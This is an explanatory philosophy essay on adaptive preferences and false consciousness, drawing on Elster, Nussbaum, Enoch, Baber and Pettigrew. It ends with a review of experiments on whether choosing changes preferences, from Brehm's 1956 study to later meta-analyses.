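# Adaptive preferences and false consciousness: can distorted preferences be identified and corrected?

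## What are adaptive preferences and false consciousness, and why are they a problem?

An adaptive preference is a preference between two options that a person forms or reverses because one of them is out of her reach, not because of what the options are like. False consciousness consists of false or unsupported beliefs about one's society, or one's place in it, that help sustain an unjust arrangement. Philosophers, economists and social critics use both ideas to explain why people who live under oppression, deprivation or manipulation often do not object, and why some sincerely say they want things as they are. Both ideas are contentious because whoever applies them claims to know something about another person's wants or beliefs that that person does not know or accept.

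The philosopher Richard Pettigrew writes in *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (Blog of the APA, 2026) that different fields discuss the same cases as false consciousness, adaptive preferences and deformed desires. "Distorted preference" is a convenient umbrella term for any preference that a critic thinks should count for less because oppression, deprivation or manipulation shaped it. Using the term does not imply that the critic is right.

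### Preference, feasibility and welfare

A preference is a ranking of one option over another, and a person may hold it whether or not she can get either. Her feasible set contains the options that she can get, or believes she can get. The economist Paul Samuelson championed a different view, on which a preference is simply whatever a person's choices reveal. Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development*, objects that this leaves no room for wishes that never turn into action. The objection matters here because nobody chooses or turns down an option that she cannot get, so someone who looks only at choices cannot describe an adaptive preference. The alternative, which Nussbaum finds in Gary Becker and Amartya Sen, treats preferences as psychological states that, together with beliefs, explain choices.

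Welfare is how well a person's life goes for her. There are three main families of theories about it. Hedonists hold that welfare is pleasure and the absence of pain. Preference-satisfaction theorists hold that it is getting what one prefers, or what one would prefer under better conditions. Others hold that some things, such as health, knowledge or friendship, are good for a person whether or not she wants or enjoys them. Much of economics relies on preference satisfaction, and the motive is respectable. John Harsanyi, whom Nussbaum discusses at length, held as a principle that the only ultimate test of what is good for someone is what that person wants. Adaptive preferences are especially awkward for this principle.

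### From the fox to the brick kiln

The standard illustration of adaptive preferences is the fable of the fox and the grapes. Jon Elster, the social theorist who coined the term, opens the chapter *Sour grapes* in his 1983 book with La Fontaine's version. A nearly starving fox sees ripe grapes at the top of a trellis. He cannot reach them, so he declares them too green and fit only for louts. La Fontaine asks whether this was not better than complaining.

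In his preface to a later edition of Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983), Richard Holton notes that the fable is a slightly inaccurate illustration. The fox wrongly believes that the grapes are sour. If he had stopped wanting them instead, he would have made no mistake. In either case, his preference is adaptive because it came from learning that he cannot have the grapes, not from learning anything about their taste. As Enoch (2020) puts it in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, the height of the grapes is no evidence that they are sour and at most a reason to hope that they are.

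In the cases that now dominate the discussion, other people set the limits and often profit from them, unlike in the fable of the fox and the grapes, where nobody put the grapes out of reach on purpose. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen drew attention to people whose deprivation is so entrenched that they adjust their desires to the little that seems possible, and who may then report no great dissatisfaction.

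Nussbaum's example is Jayamma, a labourer at an Indian brick kiln. The kiln paid women less than men for heavier work and denied them promotion. Her husband spent his earnings on himself, so Jayamma supported the children from her own wages, and she also did all the housework. She did not protest about any of this. She was not timid, and Nussbaum calls her a great defender of her bodily integrity, but she thought her wages and marriage were the way things were and would remain, and she did not waste time longing for anything else. According to Nussbaum, she did not even have a sense that anyone was wronging her.

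The test case comes from Enoch, who takes it from Natalie Stoljar, who drew on reports by Serene Khader. A young woman grows up in a very conservative society, perhaps in South Asia, where women commonly go short of food, or even starve themselves, so that their husbands and sons can eat well beyond their needs. She does the same, partly because of her community's norms, but also because she would rather her husband had more than enough than that she had enough. Enoch adds that "preference" may not fully describe her motive. She may be acting on her values, or on a principle about what a wife owes, so any conclusion about adaptive preferences has to apply to adaptive commitments as well.

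It is harder to say how closely real households fit the story. *Micronutrients and Wife's Bargaining Power* (2017), a World Bank working paper, compares what household members eat with what they need. It reports no gap between the sexes in calories, but a marked gap in several critical nutrients among children, adolescents and adults. It also reports that pregnant and lactating women fall well short of their requirements for most of these nutrients. These figures do not show who chose how the food was divided, so they cannot establish that any woman prefers to go short. They do suggest that a woman may not easily notice the shortage, since a meal can have enough calories and still lack nutrients she needs.

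### Elster's question

Utilitarians judge an arrangement by the welfare it produces, and many of them measure welfare by satisfied wants. Elster asked, first in the essay *Sour grapes* (1982) and then in the book, why satisfying wants should be the test of justice if the limits being judged have shaped those wants.

Suppose a planner has to decide whether to let the fox into the vineyard with a ladder. If she asks him before he discovers that the grapes are out of reach, he prefers eating them to going without, and she concludes that keeping him out would make him worse off. If she asks him afterwards, he prefers to go without, and keeping him out appears to do him no harm. The grapes and his hunger are the same. His preference changed only because he was excluded, and that change removed the evidence that excluding him harms him. An official who visited the underfed woman and counted only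 what the members of the household wanted would likewise find nothing wrong with how she was fed.

Holton finds two complaints in Elster's argument. The first is that utilitarians lose their guide to action. If wants adapted without limit, people would end up satisfied whatever the planner did, so she could not use satisfaction to choose between policies. This complaint requires no view about what is good for the fox, but it does require complete adaptation, which is a limiting case. How far actual people adapt is a question for psychologists and economists. The second complaint is that satisfying an adapted want is not good enough, because the fox would have done better with the grapes. This is hard to deny, but it assumes a standard of doing better other than the fox's current preference. A determined preference-satisfaction theorist will either reject that assumption or look for another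 preference the grapes would have satisfied, such as the fox's preference not to be hungry.

Adaptive preferences are a problem for hedonists too. Nussbaum opens her chapter with a passage from Rabindranath Tagore's story "Letter from a Wife", in which a doctor assumes that the squalid women's quarters must be a constant source of pain to the women who live there. The wife replies that neglect does not seem unjust to people who think little of themselves, and so it does not hurt them. A hedonist can count the hunger that the underfed woman presumably feels, but if she also feels pride in her sacrifice, that pleasure might outweigh the pain.

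Anyone who believes in goods that do not depend on wants can readily say that the underfed woman is badly off, though they must contradict her own judgment to do so. Nussbaum takes this approach with her list of central capabilities, but she recognizes the danger in it. She rejects the view that all existing preferences count equally for political purposes, because it would imply that Jayamma's wages should stay where they are simply because Jayamma accepts them. She also rejects the view that people's desires have no bearing on what is good for them, because it shows too little respect for what they have learned from living their own lives. She plausibly holds that the truth lies somewhere between these views, but it is hard to say where.

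Adaptive preferences are also a problem for people who never add up anyone's welfare, because they rely on consent. Pettigrew imagines that you admire an ornament on a friend's shelf and she offers it to you. Ordinarily you would do nothing wrong by taking it. But suppose she always wants others to have what they want because her family punished her whenever she sought something for herself. Her generosity is real, she endorses it on reflection, and there is nothing bad about generosity. Pettigrew still thinks it wrong to take the ornament, though less wrong than taking it without an offer. Not everyone will share this intuition as strongly, but if it is even partly right, the underfed woman's sincere "yes" does not settle whether her husband may accept the food.

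### The history of "false consciousness"

Roberts (2024), in *Ideology and Self-Emancipation*, traces the idea of false consciousness, which is older than the phrase, to the English radical William Benbow. In 1832 Benbow asked whether anything could have reduced the people to their present condition if they had understood their true interests. He believed that they had both the power to free themselves and every reason to use it. Since they did not, he concluded that something was keeping them from seeing this, and he blamed superstition and prejudice, which the ruling classes encouraged because they benefited. But inaction by itself is poor evidence of ignorance, since people who understand their interests perfectly well may still not act because they are afraid or because no one wants to move first.

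The term "false consciousness" comes from a letter that Friedrich Engels, Karl Marx's collaborator, wrote on 14 July 1893. In *Engels to Franz Mehring*, he describes ideology as a process that a thinker carries out consciously, "but with a false consciousness", because the thinker does not know the real motives that drive him. Engels had in mind jurists, theologians, philosophers and historians who suppose that ideas come only from earlier ideas. Such people attribute Adam Smith's victory over the mercantilists to thought alone and overlook the economic changes behind it. Marx himself never used the term. According to *Marx and the Missing Theory of Ideology*, his writings contain elements of three accounts of ideology (as a superstructure, as the ruling ideas of the rulers, and as false consciousness), which he never developed in any detail and which may not be compatible.

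The use of "false consciousness" to describe workers who accept their lot owes most to the Hungarian philosopher György Lukács, not to Engels. In *History and Class Consciousness* (1923), Lukács used the term for the distorted view of society that whole classes acquire from the way they live under capitalism. He contrasted this view with what the members of a class would think if they could grasp their situation, and the interests that go with it, as a whole, and he regarded the distorted view as a stage on the way to that understanding. Engels had used the term for a thinker who is wrong about his own motives, whereas Lukács measured people against thoughts they did not have, which someone else would have to work out. Later writers applied the term to oppression by sex, race and sexual orientation.

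### What "false" means

In a text reprinted in Eagleton's *Ideology* (1994), the philosopher Raymond Geuss asked what could make a "form of consciousness" false. By this term he means a constellation of beliefs, attitudes and dispositions. He found three kinds of answer in the literature: its beliefs, function and origin.

The most straightforward fault is in the beliefs themselves. The evidence may fail to support them, or people may mistake what kind of belief they hold. Geuss's examples include taking a value judgment for a statement of fact, one group's interest for everyone's, and a social phenomenon for a natural one. A woman who thinks that women are meant by nature to eat last makes the last of these mistakes. Geuss also includes self-fulfilling beliefs that people don't recognise as self-fulfilling. Nussbaum reports what amounts to an example from Becker's Nobel address, in which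 women and members of minorities who grow up believing that they cannot do certain things invest too little in their own education and so become less productive. Their belief comes true because they hold it, and their mistake is to think it would have been true anyway.

Other theorists call a form of consciousness false because of what it does, typically because it supports or legitimises domination. Geuss has doubts about this. If people believe that their rulers are strong and ruthless and that resistance is futile, the belief helps keep the rulers in power, but it may also be accurate. A belief's harmful function is a reason to dislike it. To call it a delusion, we would also have to claim that people hold it only because they don't know what it does, and would drop it if they found out.

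A well-known objection to appeals to origins, such as Engels's, is that how someone came by a belief does not settle whether it is true. Geuss allows one way around this objection. People may hold a set of beliefs from a motive that they could not acknowledge without seeing that they had no reason to hold them. Perhaps the underfed woman believes that good wives eat last only because the thought spares her from resenting her husband. Geuss leaves open whether cases this pure exist, and it is unclear how an observer would recognise one.

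Defining false consciousness as false or unsupported beliefs that help keep an unjust arrangement going combines the test of belief with the test of function. A correct belief that one's rulers are ruthless therefore doesn't count, even if it helps keep them in power. Michael Rosen, who also understands ideology as false consciousness, wants a broader definition that doesn't limit falsehood to propositions, and he suggests the word "defective" for readers uncomfortable with that use of "false". Self-contempt, for example, might be defective in his sense without being a belief. But it is much less clear how to assess an attitude than a belief, which can be checked against the facts.

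### Beliefs and wants

False consciousness mainly concerns what people believe, while adaptive preference concerns what they want. Enoch describes a low-paid Walmart employee who believes he lives in a land of unlimited opportunity, and votes accordingly, although nobody in his family has ever gone to college and probably nobody will. His belief about his society is false, but he may still want wealth as much as anyone, and Enoch himself is unsure whether the case involves an adaptive preference. The underfed woman, by contrast, might know exactly what her body lacks and that the custom serves the men, yet no longer want an equal share, even if offered one, because she grew up where it was never available. She would then have an adaptive preference that doesn't depend on a false belief. A person can also have both, like La Fontaine's fox, who can't reach the grapes on the high trellis, so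 he comes to believe falsely that they are unripe and stops wanting them.

In practice it can be hard to tell which condition a person has. Jayamma believed that nothing would change, and she may have been right. She did not see her wages as unjust, perhaps because she had a false belief about justice, lacked the relevant concept, or had stopped wanting more. The difference matters because information can help someone who is misinformed about nutrition or wages, but may do nothing for someone who already has the facts right.

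Two questions therefore need separate answers. Can anyone, including the woman herself, identify her preference as distorted, and by what standard: her other preferences, the history of this one, or her welfare? And if it is distorted, can she or anyone else correct it? Nussbaum met severely malnourished women in a desert region of Andhra Pradesh who, before a government consciousness-raising programme arrived, had not thought of themselves as malnourished or felt angry about their condition. Afterwards they protested to the local government for clean water, electricity and a health visitor, and they were pleased with the change. Their wants had changed, but calling the change a correction requires some way of telling a better preference from a worse one. Nussbaum concedes this about the videos that a women's organisation in Ahmedabad shows to poor women to give them confidence: if the videos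 had taught the women to hide in the house all day, nobody would call the result progress. Even with a sound test, we might establish beyond doubt that the underfed woman's preference is distorted and still leave her content with too little food, seeing no reason to want more.

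## How does an adaptive preference differ from making the best of a bad situation?

The underfed woman may have stopped wanting an equal share of the food, or she may want one as much as ever but see no way to get it. A visitor at dinner would see the same thing in both cases, but her preference has adapted only if she has stopped wanting an equal share.

Enoch illustrates the difference with a less painful example. A teenager with some talent for both music and philosophy would rather be a great composer than a philosopher, and rather be a philosopher than a lawyer. She discovers that she is nowhere near talented enough to compose great music but could be a decent philosopher, so she chooses philosophy.

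A woman who wants to be a great composer learns that she lacks the talent and chooses philosophy instead. Writers often present cases like this as adaptive preferences, but Enoch complains that they forget to say what she prefers philosophy to. If she prefers it to law, her preference hasn't adapted, because she already ranked philosophy above law before she learned she lacked the talent. She has taken her second choice because she can't have her first. Her preference has adapted only if she now ranks philosophy above composing, so that she would turn down a career as a great composer even if she acquired the talent. She must also have changed her mind because composing was out of reach, not because she learned something about composing.

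Her choices won't tell us which has happened:

| Her ranking after the bad news | What she picks from philosophy and law | What she would pick if she could also compose |
|---|---|---|
| Composer, philosopher, lawyer (unchanged) | Philosophy | Composing |
| Philosopher, composer, lawyer (adapted) | Philosophy | Philosophy |

Of the six ways to rank philosophy, law and composing, three put philosophy above law. Composing comes first in one of these, second in another and last in the third. So we can't tell where she ranks composing from her choice of philosophy over law.

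The same is true of the underfed woman. Suppose she could eat properly and keep her standing in the family, go short and keep her standing, or eat properly and lose it. Custom rules out the first option. If she would like that option best, she goes short only to keep her standing. If her preference has adapted, she would rather go short even if she could eat properly and keep her standing. She goes short in both cases. Enoch finds it a little forced to describe her as missing an option, and perhaps it is, but the description shows that we would need to know whether she would prefer to eat properly if her standing were safe.

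### What adaptation is easily confused with

As a first approximation, Enoch adopts Donald Bruckner's definition of an adaptive preference as one "regimented in response to an agent's set of feasible options". This definition is too broad. People who learn that something is out of reach, or harder to reach than they thought, may change what they do or say without changing how they rank the options. Sometimes they do change the ranking, but for good reasons.

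The simplest example is giving up something you still want because getting it would be too hard or would mean losing something else. If the fox can get the grapes only by an exhausting and dangerous climb, he may sensibly give up, but he still prefers having them to not having them, other things being equal. Pettigrew (2024), in *When are choices, actions, and consent based on adaptive preferences nonautonomous?*, describes a gay man who grows up in a religious community that abhors his sexuality. Perhaps he would rather have a relationship with a woman and stay in the community than have a relationship with a man and be thrown out. In that case he has taken the loss of his community into account, and his preferences haven't adapted. His preference is adaptive only if he comes to prefer relationships with women whatever the effect on his membership. In practice the distinction can be hard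 to draw, because penalties can also change what people want. In Pettigrew's version of the underfed woman, her society heavily penalizes women who don't make the sacrifice, and she comes to value it under this pressure. Such a woman might start going without enough food to avoid a penalty, and later do so even when there was no penalty to avoid.

People also change their preferences because they learn something. If the teenager comes to prefer philosophy because she finds out that philosophers make a living much more easily than musicians, she is responding to what the two careers are like. If she had evidence for that belief but it turns out to be false, she is still responding to evidence about the careers, and her preference rests on an ordinary mistake.

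Preferences based on wishful beliefs are harder to classify. Enoch thinks the fox who decides that the grapes are sour has an adaptive preference and isn't merely misinformed. The fox believes they are sour only because he can't have them, so his situation shapes his preference indirectly, through the belief. But real people usually have some evidence for the beliefs that suit them. Suppose the teenager turns against composing because she hears that composers lead lonely lives, which may well be true. To know whether she is being wishful, we would have to know whether she would have found this as persuasive the week before her teacher told her that she had no future in music.

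Sometimes a person's preference stays the same and only what they are willing to say changes. The economist and political scientist Timur Kuran introduced the term "preference falsification" in 1987 for misrepresenting one's preference under perceived public pressure. An underfed woman who tells a visitor, within earshot of her husband's family, that she has plenty may still want more rice. Researchers can promise anonymity or run a list experiment, in which people report only how many statements on a list they agree with, and the sensitive statement appears on only some lists. These methods help if the woman knows what she wants and is hiding it from other people, but not if she has also persuaded herself that she has plenty.

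Kuran also argues that hidden preferences turn into sincere ones over time. People who pretend to support an arrangement have to keep quiet about the reasons against it, so their children grow up without hearing those reasons and may end up sincerely supporting the arrangement. *When Microcredit Doesn't Empower Poor Women* (2020) raises the related worry that habitual deceit can blur the boundary between rational choice and rationalisation within one person's life. A woman who has told everyone for twenty years that she isn't hungry may no longer know whether she is pretending.

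The most troublesome mistake is to confuse an adaptive preference with acceptance of the least bad offer. Feminist writers call one form of such acceptance "bargaining with patriarchy", in which a woman goes along with terms she would reject if she had better ones, because they bring her some security or standing. Enoch's example comes from John Stuart Mill's 1859 remarks on Mormon polygamy. Mill wrote that where custom teaches women that marriage is the one thing they need, many would understandably rather be one of several wives than not be a wife at all. That preference may be entirely rational, and it is not adaptive. A wife's preference to stay is not adaptive either if she stays because of what she would lose by leaving, even if it is unjust that she would lose so much. It begins to look adaptive only if she would choose to be a third wife over living in a more egalitarian society that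 was really open to her. Enoch considers it crucial to distinguish an unjust society that only limits a woman's options from one that also shapes what she wants. If it only limits her options, her preferences among those that remain are entirely her own.

Enoch therefore reserves the term "adaptive preference" for preferences that people form or revise in light of what is feasible. The options being compared must stay the same throughout, and feasibility must not directly affect how desirable any of them is. On this definition, a fox who leaves the vineyard admitting that the grapes are sweet does not have an adaptive preference. Enoch concedes that the definition leaves fewer clear cases than one might expect, and that nearly every supposed case will be open to dispute.

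Writers disagree about whether conscious changes in preference count as adaptive. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, follows Elster in requiring that the change be unconscious. This excludes what Elster calls character planning, in which people deliberately reshape their wants to fit what they can have. Enoch counts conscious changes as well. According to LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, Elster's sour grapes are only one type of adaptation, in which people react without noticing it to the discomfort of wanting what they cannot get. How common adaptive preferences are therefore depends on which of these changes a writer counts.

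### Would the preference reverse?

If choices among the available options can't reveal an adaptive preference, an obvious test is to make the missing option available and see how the person responds. Elster proposed something close to this in his 1982 essay, while distinguishing adaptation from learning.

Elster's example is a farm labourer who would rather stay in the countryside, although factory workers in the city earn more. Amartya Sen had pointed out that such a man's reluctance to move need not last, since his tastes may change once he has moved. If he moves and comes to prefer the city, he may have learned what city life is like, or he may have grown used to it and resigned himself. Elster suggests that we can tell which by considering what would happen if he went back. He should still prefer the city if he has learned something, because he keeps that knowledge, but his preference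 should reverse if he has merely adapted.

Elster did not offer this as a strict criterion. Addiction also changes preferences in ways that returning to the earlier situation doesn't undo, even though the addict hasn't learned anything. And people who have learned something can change their minds again, for instance by learning more. Reversal also occurs in people who want whatever they can't have. Elster calls their preferences counteradaptive, and imagines someone who prefers London while living in Paris and Paris while living in London. Her preferences depend on what is available as much as the resigned labourer's do, but in the opposite direction. A reversal is therefore a sign that someone's preference depends on her situation, but we have to look at which way it moved to know whether she was adapting to that situation.

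The test works best for people who have experienced both options. Suppose a celebrated musician tells our teenager that her teacher was wrong, and she abandons philosophy the same afternoon. If she had sincerely ranked philosophy above composing until then, she very likely did so only because composing seemed out of reach. But suppose she gets the news ten years later and stays in philosophy. Her adaptation may have outlasted its cause, or she may have found out how much she likes philosophy, so that a preference that began as an adaptation now rests on experience. The test can't distinguish between these explanations, and if we took every preference that survives it to be sound, we would approve the most thoroughly adapted ones.

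The underfed woman's case is harder still. She grew up with the custom, so we can't return her to an earlier situation, and she may have no earlier preference to recover. We could offer her an equal share, with a credible promise that nobody would think less of her. If she refused, she might be expressing a settled preference, or she might not believe the promise. If she accepted, we would not know whether she had just regained a preference for an equal share or had wanted one all along and accepted less as part of a bargain. The offer may also teach her something, if only that other families eat differently, in which case a change of mind would come from learning.

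### What people wanted all along

When the grapes come within the fox's reach, he jumps for them. Elster would infer that the fox's desire for the grapes had disappeared and returned. Baber (2017), in *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?*, infers instead that the fox preferred them all along and was deceiving himself when he thought otherwise.

Baber reaches this conclusion by distinguishing preference from desire. She thinks Elster and Nussbaum mean by desire something a person feels, such as a craving. A preference is a disposition to choose. Someone prefers one thing to another if she would choose it after due deliberation, given all the relevant information. She may not know she has the preference. For example, a student who signs up for Spanish may prefer Sanskrit without ever having heard of it. A craving can also disappear while the preference remains. Baber says that as a dieter she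 no longer craves crusty bread and smelly cheese and walks past them in the supermarket, but she would gorge on both if she could without gaining weight.

On this view, most of the people cited as having adaptive preferences have stopped yearning for something better without changing their preferences. According to Baber, Jayamma would most like a better job and no feelings of outrage, then her present job without outrage, and last her present job with it. She has good reason to think she can't get a better job, so she stays calm and does as well as she can. Vasanti, another of the women in Nussbaum's book, stayed for years with a husband who beat her because she believed she would otherwise have to beg and sleep in the street, which she thought was worse. Her belief was reasonable, because custom was against her family taking her back, but it was false. Her family did take her back, and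 she left him without having to change her preferences.

Baber interprets the case of the malnourished women of Andhra Pradesh in the same way. Nussbaum writes that the government programme challenged their entrenched preferences, but Baber doubts that the women, if asked beforehand, would have said they liked malnutrition and dirty water. In her view, they saw no point in getting upset because things had always been bad and nothing anyone did had made a difference, and they learned from the programme that things could be improved.

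If Baber is right, adaptive preferences are much less of a problem for preference-satisfaction theorists than the previous discussion suggested. These women are badly off because they can't get what they prefer, and one can say so without contradicting them or listing things that are good for everyone. Baber does adjust the theory so that preferences show only which of two lives is better for a person, not whether she is well off. Otherwise, the theory would absurdly imply that nearly everyone is well off, since almost any condition is preferable to something worse. By her own ranking, Vasanti was better off with her husband than on the street, but she was still badly off. So a government shouldn't be satisfied with supplying the least bad option, and should try to add better ones.

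Surveys of women's attitudes are a harder case for Baber, because the women appear to approve of what happens to them. She cites a report that 96 per cent of women in Rwanda told the World Values Survey that wife-beating can be justified. In her view, many of them took the question to be about the rules where they live. Someone who has never come across a different code of conduct may not distinguish between what the local code permits and what is right. In Nigeria, the share of women who said it was all right for a husband to beat his wife fell from 44 per cent in 2003 to 21 per cent in 2013, and research in several countries found that education and household wealth were the most consistent predictors of rejecting the practice. We would expect these findings whether women were learning about alternatives or schooling had changed their values, so they give little reason to favour either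 Baber or her opponents.

Some of Baber's conclusion also comes from defining a person's preferences as what she would choose with all the relevant information. On that definition, a badly misinformed woman already counts as preferring a better life, even if she now sincerely ranks it below the one she has. And if the fox's jumping when the grapes return shows what he preferred all along, then no preference that reverses when an option returns can ever have been adaptive, although Elster treated such reversals as a sign of adaptation. But the return of the grapes might have changed the fox's preference instead of revealing it. Suppose we had asked him, while they were still out of reach, whether he would eat them if someone fetched a ladder, and he had honestly said no. Baber has to say that he was wrong about himself, but it is at least as natural to say that he ranked the grapes lower then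 and ranks them higher now.

Baber's more important point doesn't depend on the definition. Jayamma's silence about her wages is no evidence that she would refuse higher ones, and her decision not to waste energy on being angry is what we would expect of a sensible person who was stuck. Baber objects that Nussbaum is speculating when she reports that Jayamma lacked a sense of being wronged, since Nussbaum never discussed with Jayamma what rights she thought she had. But Baber hasn't asked Jayamma either, and her ranking of Jayamma's options is also conjecture, though surely a plausible one.

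### Full endorsement

Baber accepts that preferences can really change. During a 1973 bank robbery in Stockholm, several employees held hostage in the vault became attached to the robbers. One of them, Kristin Ehnmark, begged the prime minister by telephone to let her leave with the robbers, and later said that in such a situation all one's values change in some way. Unlike the fox, the hostages didn't take the chance to escape when they had it. Baber observes that Stockholm syndrome is rare and suggests that adaptive preference among deprived women is probably rare too. This argument is weak, because few people are ever held hostage, whereas a great many grow up with customs about who eats first. We can also learn little about the effects of a childhood from what happens to a handful of adults in a crisis.

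Her account also doesn't cover people who would turn down the better option. Pettigrew imagines a lesbian woman in Britain in 2012, two years before she could have married the person she loved. Because marriage isn't available to her, she comes to prefer staying unmarried. If she would refuse a proposal even after the law changed, she has no frustrated preference for marriage that could explain what is wrong with her situation. The underfed woman, as Enoch describes her, is a more troubling example because she identifies with her preference so completely that no part of her rebels against it. Even if she knew everything about nutrition and were promised that nobody would hold an equal share against her, she would still want her husband to have more than enough.

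Philosophers made these people up, so we can't use them to estimate how common such people are. But they do show that Baber's argument can't fully answer the problem, even if it is correct about Jayamma and Vasanti.

People disagree about the numbers partly because those who work on poverty and development often use the term more broadly. A review of Serene Khader's *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* describes her concern as practical and moral. Oppressed people act in ways that help to maintain their conditions, but it seems cruel or unfair to take from them what they claim to prefer. A category based on such behaviour can include a woman who has internalised her community's norms, one who is striking the best bargain she can, and one who doesn't know that anyone lives differently. Only the first is likely to have an adaptive preference in Enoch's sense. Postcolonial feminist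 critics have complained that theorists too readily assume that women in the global South are of this first kind, and so portray them as dupes of patriarchy. Khader believes that development workers, as well as theorists, can learn from this complaint.

An aid worker who wants to help the underfed woman has to find out more than whether she is content. If she is bargaining, a lecture on self-respect would be insulting, and she needs a way to eat properly without losing her place in the family. If she would turn down an equal share even if she faced no penalty for taking it, a better offer won't make any difference. Finding out which is true would require questioning her closely about her marriage and why she stays in it, and Enoch warns that such an inquiry may itself be morally unacceptable.

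## What is the evidence that people's preferences adapt to their circumstances?

Researchers could test whether preferences ever adapt by putting something out of people's reach and seeing whether those people then rank it lower. Psychologists have come fairly close to doing this in studies using toasters, art prints and test scores. Economists and health researchers, who study people in much worse circumstances, have mostly had to rely on what those people say about their lives.

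Growing happier in bad circumstances, or reporting good health, does not show that a person's preferences have adapted, although writers on the subject often cite such facts as evidence that they have. A woman may grow happier on too little food while still wanting more. She may also tell a surveyor that she is well because she has never known better health.

### Liking what you chose

Brehm's *Postdecision Changes in the Desirability of Alternatives* (1956) describes an experiment with 225 female psychology students at the University of Minnesota. Brehm told them they were doing consumer research and asked each to rate eight products, including a toaster, a desk lamp and a portable radio, on a scale from 1 to 8. As payment, most of them could choose one of two products they had rated to take home. Brehm boxed the chosen product, put it with the student's belongings, and asked her to rate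 all eight again.

When the two products had started with similar ratings, the chosen one's rating rose by 0.26 points and the rejected one's fell by 0.66, after Brehm corrected for the tendency of ratings to drift back towards the middle. The gap between them therefore grew by 0.92 points, compared with 0.62 when the rejected product had started two or three points behind. The difference between these increases was not statistically significant. Among students who had also read short reports on the products' good and bad points, the difference was larger and statistically significant.

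Brehm was testing Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, on which people feel uncomfortable when something they know counts against what they have done, and try to remove the discomfort. A student who took the toaster still knows that the radio was good, and she will feel better about her choice if she thinks less of the radio. She is then rather like the fox with the grapes, because she has come to think that something she can't have isn't worth having.

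But she gave up the radio by choice. Brehm also gave 30 students a product without letting them choose, to check whether people simply like whatever they own, and their ratings of the gift did not change. The underfed woman is more like these students, because custom set her portion for her. If people revise their preferences to justify their choices, we should expect the least revision from those who had no choice. A sample of 30 students is too small to establish that, though, and we can't tell from their ratings of the gift whether they thought less of the products they didn't get.

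### Change of mind or measurement error?

Psychologists replicated Brehm's result for half a century. In 2010, Chen and Risen pointed out in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* that his method would produce the same result even if nobody's preferences changed.

However, ratings measure preferences imperfectly, and choices provide further information about them. Let D be how much more a person really likes print 1 than print 2, and suppose that D never changes. Suppose also that, among people whose first ratings put print 1 ahead by g, the average D is g. Those who then choose print 1 will mostly be people who like it more than their ratings suggested, so their average D is above g. The average D among those who choose print 2 is below g. When everyone rates the prints again, their new ratings reflect D plus new errors. The gap therefore widens on average among people who chose print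 1 and shrinks or reverses among people who chose print 2. In both groups, the chosen print gains on the rejected one on average, even though no one's preferences have changed.

Chen and Risen find the same mistake in a 2007 experiment on four-year-olds and capuchin monkeys by Egan, Santos and Bloom. Each child chose between two of three items they seemed to like equally, then between the rejected item and the third. Children picked the rejected item only 37 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent when they had made no earlier choice, and the experimenters concluded that rejecting it had made it less attractive. But the children may have had slight, fixed preferences all along. If a child chose item A over item B, three rankings are possible (ABC, ACB and CAB), and only the first puts B above C. We should then expect children who chose A over B to pick B over C about a third of the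 time.

To separate the two explanations, Chen and Risen asked 80 students to rank fifteen art prints twice and to choose between the prints they had first ranked seventh and ninth. Half the students made the choice before the second ranking and half made it afterward. Among those who chose before it, the chosen and rejected prints moved apart by an average of 2.20 places. Among those who chose afterward, the prints they would later choose and reject moved apart by 1.75 places. The choice can't have caused that movement, and the difference between the two figures could easily be due to chance.

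Brehm excluded 48 students who chose the product they had rated lower. He reported in a footnote that excluding them could not explain his results, because their ratings also tended to shift in favour of what they had chosen. But we would expect the same shift if those students had liked the product more all along. In Chen and Risen's study, students who later chose the print they had first ranked ninth over the one they had ranked seventh had already shifted the two prints by a total of 3.36 places in its favour before they were offered the choice.

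In a second experiment, with 100 students, Chen and Risen promised everyone the print they chose, so that they would have more to justify. The prints moved apart by 1.94 places among students who chose first and by 0.94 among those who chose afterwards. The one-place difference might be a real effect of choosing, but it narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. Chen and Risen concluded that the older experiments could not show that choices change preferences, but they did not rule out that choices sometimes do.

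Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, later argued that Chen and Risen's theorem is incorrect as stated and holds only under narrower conditions. Their argument weakens the case for dismissing all the earlier work on mathematical grounds, but it doesn't affect the experiments, in which students' rankings moved towards choices they had not yet made.

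### What survived the correction

One way around the problem is to arrange choices that reveal nothing about the chooser's existing preferences. Sharot (2010) had people choose between holiday destinations they believed were shown too briefly to notice, when in fact the outcome was random. People afterwards gave higher ratings to destinations they thought they had picked, but not to destinations a computer had picked for them. Johansson (2013) had people choose between photographs of faces, then sometimes used sleight of hand to give them the face they had turned down as if it were their choice. They later tended to prefer that face.

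*Do Choices Affect Preferences?* was less favourable, finding no change after choosing in an experiment where participants had to compare the items directly instead of rating them one by one. The best overall estimate comes from *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, in which Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021) combined 43 studies that had corrected for Chen and Risen's problem, with 2,191 participants in all. They found that choosing shifted people's evaluations by 0.40 of a standard deviation (95 per cent confidence interval 0.32 to 0.49), with no sign that unpublished studies with no effect explained the result.

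So choosing something probably does make people think somewhat better of it, but it is less certain how far this extends beyond ratings. In *Does choice change preferences?*, Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021) object that psychologists have relied heavily on hypothetical choices between things people know little about, such as holidays described only by place name. They used lotteries with real payoffs instead. In the first stage, one lottery in each pair was plainly better, for instance because it offered the same prizes with a higher chance of the larger one. They decided at random which lottery was better, so they could control what people chose without deceiving them. In the second stage, people chose between the lottery they had just taken or turned down and a new one that was neither clearly better nor clearly worse.

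The analysis included 586 people, each of whom made eight second-stage choices. Those who had earlier taken the original lotteries picked them 6.05 times on average, and those who had earlier turned them down picked them 6.02 times. Having chosen a lottery made no detectable difference. But the experiment doesn't test Festinger's explanation, because nobody has to justify taking a lottery that is better in every way. A 40 per cent chance of £4.20 is also harder to reinterpret than a holiday or a marriage. The underfed woman probably can't talk herself out of feeling hungry, but she may be able to change her mind about how her hunger reflects on her as a wife.

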